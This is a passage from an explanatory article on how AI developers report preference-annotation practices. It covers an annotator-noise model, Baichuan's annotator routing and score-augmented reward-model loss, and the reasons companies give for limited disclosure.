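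The checks matter because careless preference labels are hard to spot. A wrong label on a photograph of a cat is plainly wrong, but two careful people can disagree about which of two poems is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the problem by assuming that an annotator considers some pairs properly and guesses on the rest. If a proportion $p$ of careful people would choose response A, and the annotator is careful on a proportion $\eta$ of pairs, then

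$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

If careful annotators prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, an annotator who guesses on half the pairs will choose A 55% of the time. Detecting the preference with the same confidence then takes about four times as many labels. If a developer reports 200,000 labels without any measure of agreement or checking, those labels could be equivalent to only 50,000 careful ones on close pairs like this.

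Comparing each annotator with an expert only partly solves the problem, because the expert may have different tastes. The researchers propose testing whether each annotator's own judgments are consistent. They also cite reports that many preference datasets contain more than 20% noise.

### Matching annotators to tasks at Baichuan

*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from another Chinese developer, gives more detail about annotators' work than most of the reports in the table. It describes a classifier that labels each prompt by features such as subject, language, difficulty and the ability it tests. The system uses these labels to send the responses to annotators who specialise in that type of task. Lin and colleagues credit this with large improvements in speed and quality, but they base this on practical experience, not an experiment.

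For each prompt, Baichuan's three strongest models write five responses. Model judges then remove prompts whose responses all score highly or score nearly the same, which saves annotators from comparisons that would add little. The annotators rank the remaining responses and score each for helpfulness, fluency and safety. If they find a factual or logical error, they highlight it and add a note. If every response is poor, someone rewrites the answer.

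The team kept only Chinese and English prompts because of the languages their annotators knew, and used public datasets to cover other languages. They also disclose that people took no part in scoring some mathematics and reasoning problems with known answers, where they found a model judge's scores good enough to use directly. Disclosing either the annotators' languages or where people took no part would fill a gap in most of the rows above.

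Baichuan's account also shows why the labelling format is worth disclosing. A ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than another, so a reward model trained on rankings can put a bigger gap between two bad answers than between a bad answer and an excellent one. Because Baichuan's annotators also gave scores, the team could add them to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \alpha\left[(r_w - s_w)^2 + (r_l - s_l)^2\right]$$

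Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the annotators' normalised scores for the preferred and rejected responses, and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. Suppose an excellent answer has a normalised score of 1 and two bad ones have −0.5 and −0.7. The added term pulls the reward model's scores towards those values, which keeps the excellent answer far above both bad ones. For public datasets without suitable scores, the team set $\alpha$ to zero. A developer whose annotators only chose between two responses, as ChatGLM's did, can't use this method without collecting more judgements.

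### The case for saying little

Lin and colleagues, like Lambert, give a commercial reason for secrecy: companies often treat alignment as "a proprietary cornerstone" of training. The Skywork results give this argument some support, because if a good protocol makes labels several times more useful, competitors would benefit from seeing it.

Annotation procedures can also change during a project. The CHEEMS team spent more than six months testing and improving its checks on other preference datasets before using those checks for CheemsBench. Skywork's annotators worked through eight rounds, each concentrating on pairs like those the reward model had got wrong. The guidelines printed in a technical report might describe only the last version of a procedure, even if much of the training data came from earlier versions.

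These are better reasons for withholding labels or a detailed protocol than for withholding basic facts about them. A competitor could do little with the number of annotators, the languages they read or the share of labels that came from people. A lab whose procedures change can still report counts, as Meta did for each batch. Researchers at Xiaohongshu, also a commercial company, helped publish the CHEEMS annotators' workload and guideline.

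Most of the reasons companies gave for staying out of the Transparency Index didn't concern trade secrets. One said its team was too busy, and another didn't consider itself an AI developer. A third argued that such transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on business customers, though the three highest scorers, including IBM with 95 points out of 100, all have that focus. Contracts with data vendors needn't prevent all disclosure, and Wan and colleagues generally award the point if a company explains that an agreement forbids it to disclose something.
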